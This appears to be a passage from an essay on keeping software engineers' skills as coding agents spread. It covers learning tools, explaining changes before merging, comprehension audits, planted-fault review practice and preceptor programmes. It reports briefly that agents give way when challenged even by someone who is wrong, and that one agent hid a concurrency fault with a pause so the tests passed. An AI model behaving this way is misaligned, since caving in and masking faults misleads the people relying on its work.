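Sorting could still be useful to an employer. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, some of whom had AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it beat the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored very well and more scored very badly. An occasional test without AI would identify the juniors who were learning nothing, whom a company would miss if it looked only at the juniors' average or at the work they produced with AI.

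### Agents that teach while they work

Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, want to bring back the incidental learning that agents remove. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a program that keeps resending a failed message at fixed intervals. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and adds a small random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at once. SHIELD then works in four steps:

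1. It has the agent record what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. It compares the ideas in the change with a map of what the developer already knows, which it can start by analysing code she wrote herself.
3. If an idea looks new to her and worth teaching, it puts a question in a side panel, and she answers in her own words when she likes.
4. If her answer reveals a gap, it writes a short lesson, and later checks whether she has understood it.

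Mehra and colleagues designed SHIELD to prompt developers rarely and never interrupt them, because developers learn to ignore tools that prompt them too often. This design is also its main weakness, since an engineer with a deadline can leave its questions unanswered for months. The lessons also depend on the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may leave out the most important part. Mehra and colleagues have shown SHIELD to people inside Accenture but have not yet tested whether developers learn anything from it.

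Commercial tools have simpler versions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent has a Learning style in which it marks pieces that involve a real design decision "TODO(human)" and leaves them for the user to write. In the billing example, the agent might write the screens and leave the engineer to write the function that takes a charge out of the balance. The engineer then still does some of the building, in the parts where it probably teaches the most. But the style is only a set of instructions to the model, and a user in a hurry can switch to another.

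Tests of AI tutors that hold back the answer have given mixed results. Yao reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without the later drop in exam grades.

In *AI literacy over tool design*, Azimi (2026) expected a similar result in a seven-week master's course on data analysis. Azimi randomly assigned 16 students to a coach that gave hints but wrote no code, and let 17 others use any AI they liked. The coach allowed 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session, and students had to write a short reflection at the end. The coached students became more confident but did no better on the assignments or the concept test. Some used up their hints on the first problems, others finished with most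 of them unused, and a few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

In both groups, the students who did better had set themselves rules for using AI. Some built a solution first and used AI only to check it. Others had AI handle the syntax while they wrote the logic themselves, or withheld part of the problem from it. This is weak evidence, because the study had 33 students and no statistical tests, and good students may be more likely to make rules. But it fits the six patterns of AI use in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people with the same assistant learned very different amounts. A learning mode probably helps most when the person using it already wants to learn.

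### Explaining a change before merging it

A company can instead require engineers to understand code before they merge it. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, novices who had to explain the AI's code before using it repaired a later fault almost as often as those who had written everything by hand. This requirement addresses the claim that people who direct agents don't understand what they approve, and it doesn't depend on anyone liking it. In the trial, 72% of those who had to explain their code at first called the requirement annoying or an obstacle.

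The requirement added about 16 minutes to a 48-minute job, and people met it 6.6 times on average, so each explanation took about two and a half minutes. An engineer who opens three pull requests a day and explains one important part of each would spend seven or eight minutes a day on it. Real changes are larger than those in the trial, but even several times that long would be manageable.

Cheating is a more serious problem. In 62% of the rejected explanations, people had just repeated the AI's prompt or the names in the code. The grader in that trial was strict enough to reject these, but an engineer at work could ask a second agent to write a convincing explanation for her.

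Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a check that is harder to fake. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral examination, with too little notice to cram. The team may use AI to find and display information but not to answer questions. They must understand in depth the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their decisions, but they aren't expected to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

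The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has put the problem right, but individuals' performance reviews must not suffer. If a share f of all work would fail and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If f is 5%, that takes 90 audits. Seventeen 1.5-hour meetings with three engineers and two auditors take about 130 hours of people's time, and the auditors' preparation would probably take longer than the meetings.

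Bodkin and colleagues argue for sampling partly because nobody can give every line the attention it used to get. They studied merged pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, comparing early 2024, before agents were common, with the quarters up to June 2026. Their main figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, though this gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally. For the bulk accounts, the review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%.

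Comments thinned out much more. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on the others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting about 2.8 times as much code, and

2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

so each person's work probably attracted about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as many lines. (This is rough, because it multiplies a median by an average.) The company that ordered its engineers to double their output had the same pattern, with the typical reviewer commenting on about as many changes as ever.

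Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues designed it to reduce the risks of automated AI research at the largest AI companies, and regard wider use in software as a question for later. The current design would do little for juniors, because a team passes if at least one person can answer each question. One knowledgeable senior engineer could answer them all while the rest of the team understood nothing. A company that wanted to build skill would have to question people individually.

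### Practising on planted faults

Reviewers get little practice at finding serious faults if such faults are rare. Suppose an engineer reviews ten changes a week and one in 50 hides a serious fault. Over 50 working weeks she meets about ten, and she may never learn which ones she missed. If her company added one change with a planted fault each week, she would meet 50 more and find out the same day whether she had caught each one. Reviewing would then be much better practice than the argument about lost expertise assumes it can be.

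Some evidence supports the feedback part. Feedback helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment and the medical students who studied faulty cases, but the programmers' result came within a single session, and the medical students' result comes from another field.

Researchers have mostly used faults in code to measure reviewers rather than train them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* lists several controlled experiments that count the bugs people find under different conditions, such as with or without earlier reviewers' comments visible. In one, 183 students did five reviews each, some with a tool that turned reviewing into a game, but the game made no difference to the quality of their reviews. None of these experiments trained people on faulty designs for weeks and then gave them unfamiliar ones to review.

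An agent could easily plant faults for reviewers to find, but only the kinds it knows about. A company's past faults are probably a better source, because any fault that reached customers can be given to an engineer who has never seen it. The faults would need to vary, or reviewers might gain as little as the airline pilots did from refresher courses that included puzzling instrument readings.

Reviewers would try harder on exercises than on real changes if they knew which were which. Hiding the exercises among real changes avoids this, but the company's software has to block them from being merged even if a reviewer approves them.

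### Senior engineers who teach

Russinovich and Hanselman, in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, describe a kind of fault that agents handle badly, in which a program crashes when two of its parts run in an unlucky order. An agent tried to fix one by inserting a short pause, which only hid the fault. A junior engineer might have accepted the change if the tests stopped failing. When the user challenged the agent, it replied that its reasoning was wrong. Agents also back down when the person challenging them is wrong, so a beginner can't find out who is right by arguing. In another case, an engineer who understood the problem told the agent to insert pauses that would trigger the fault more reliably, making it easier to study.

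Both men are senior engineers at Microsoft. They want companies to keep hiring juniors and accept that they will lower output at first. Each company would assign three to five juniors to a preceptor, an experienced engineer it has trained to teach. Juniors would train in real product teams for at least a year. Their AI tools would ask them questions before generating code, and the preceptor would read their conversations with the AI to find misunderstandings. This would be very informative, but juniors who know that someone will read their questions may ask fewer honest ones.

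Hanselman got the idea from his wife's training as a nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026). LeadDev describes learners directing agents and then taking apart the code instead of writing it themselves. In their own article, Russinovich and Hanselman also ask for direct experience of implementation and debugging. That experience matters because a year spent only taking apart agents' code would include a lot of feedback but little building.

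Beane reports a similar arrangement at an investment bank. Junior analysts there had come to do little more than pull reports from software, and senior partners interpreted the reports without them. One group ignored the new routine and worked through the valuations together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that software packages everyone had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

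Nobody has published a test of the preceptor programme, and in March 2026 Russinovich and Hanselman were only considering a paper on how to implement it. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from the study of younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues. LeadDev expects that it will be hard to persuade investors to accept the cost, and companies have little reason to pay to train engineers whom competitors can hire away. Hospitals pay for preceptor programmes because replacing nurses is expensive.

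Some people in the industry think juniors need less help than this. Willison (2026) quotes the conclusion of an industry retreat that juniors are more profitable than ever because AI gets them through their unproductive first months faster. Participants worried more about mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals. Both views of juniors could be right. According to Allan's talk in InfoQ's *How Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Engineering Progression* (2026), AI removes chances to learn while letting people perform above their level of experience. A junior may therefore earn her salary from the first month and still not be on the way to becoming a senior. If the participants are right about mid-level engineers, some of them should be treated as learners too.

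### Examinations and licences

A rule for every employer would stop companies that train from losing out to companies that don't. People who approve important software could be required to hold a licence, as structural engineers are in some countries. Bodkin and colleagues point to American examination standards for nuclear plant operators and pilots, which test what a person understands. They add that such tests cover systems whose principles are well understood, unlike those of modern AI models. This matters less for the billing system, because code written by an agent follows the same principles as code written by a person.

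Beane's residents show how a licence can fail to ensure skill. If a licence required only four years of supervised work, an engineer could qualify by spending them approving agents' changes. The licence would also have to require specific work, such as a minimum number of designs she produced herself, or test her without AI.

The newer rules that Bodkin and colleagues review mostly don't test people's understanding. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but it doesn't specify how well. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's processes but not its staff's understanding. American bank regulators, who expect banks to check their mathematical models, left generative AI and agents out of their 2026 guidance because the technology is new and changing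 quickly.

### A junior engineer's week

The following week is an untested illustration, and the hours are guesses. The junior engineer works on the billing software, has been there for six months and knows the basics.

| When | What she does | Hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Writes a small feature with AI switched off, then compares it with an agent's version | 6 | Several experiments favour writing code by hand for understanding it; the comparison afterwards is untested |
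| Tuesday and Wednesday | Directs an agent on ordinary work and explains each change in her own words before asking to merge it | 16 | One randomized trial with novices, lasting two hours |
| Thursday morning | Reviews six changes, two with planted faults, and commits to a verdict on each before seeing the answers | 3 | Feedback helped within one session; longer training is untested |
| Thursday afternoon | Investigates a real fault with her preceptor, with her at the keyboard | 5 | Observational studies of engineers and surgeons |
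| Friday | Answers her preceptor's questions about one of the week's changes, without AI | 1 | Untested |
| Rest of the week | Meetings, reading and talking to the support team | 9 | |

Each learner takes six hours of the preceptor's week. Preparing the faulty changes takes perhaps one more hour in total, since all the learners can use the same ones. That comes to 25 hours for four learners and 31 for five, so a preceptor with five learners would do little other engineering unless the learners investigated faults in pairs.

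The evidence is strongest for the Monday work, but it only supports the claim that she will understand that feature. We don't know whether a year of Mondays would make her better at checking other people's designs, or whether six hours is too few or too many. She should do less of it in her first weeks, when studying explained solutions would probably teach her more.

Her preceptor could use Thursday's exercise to check whether the mix is working. With two planted faults a week, she would face about 25 in a quarter. Suppose she found ten of 25 in the first quarter, about the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If she found 18 in the second, with different faults of similar difficulty, the improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance. If she still found ten, her preceptor would have good reason to change how she spends the other four days.
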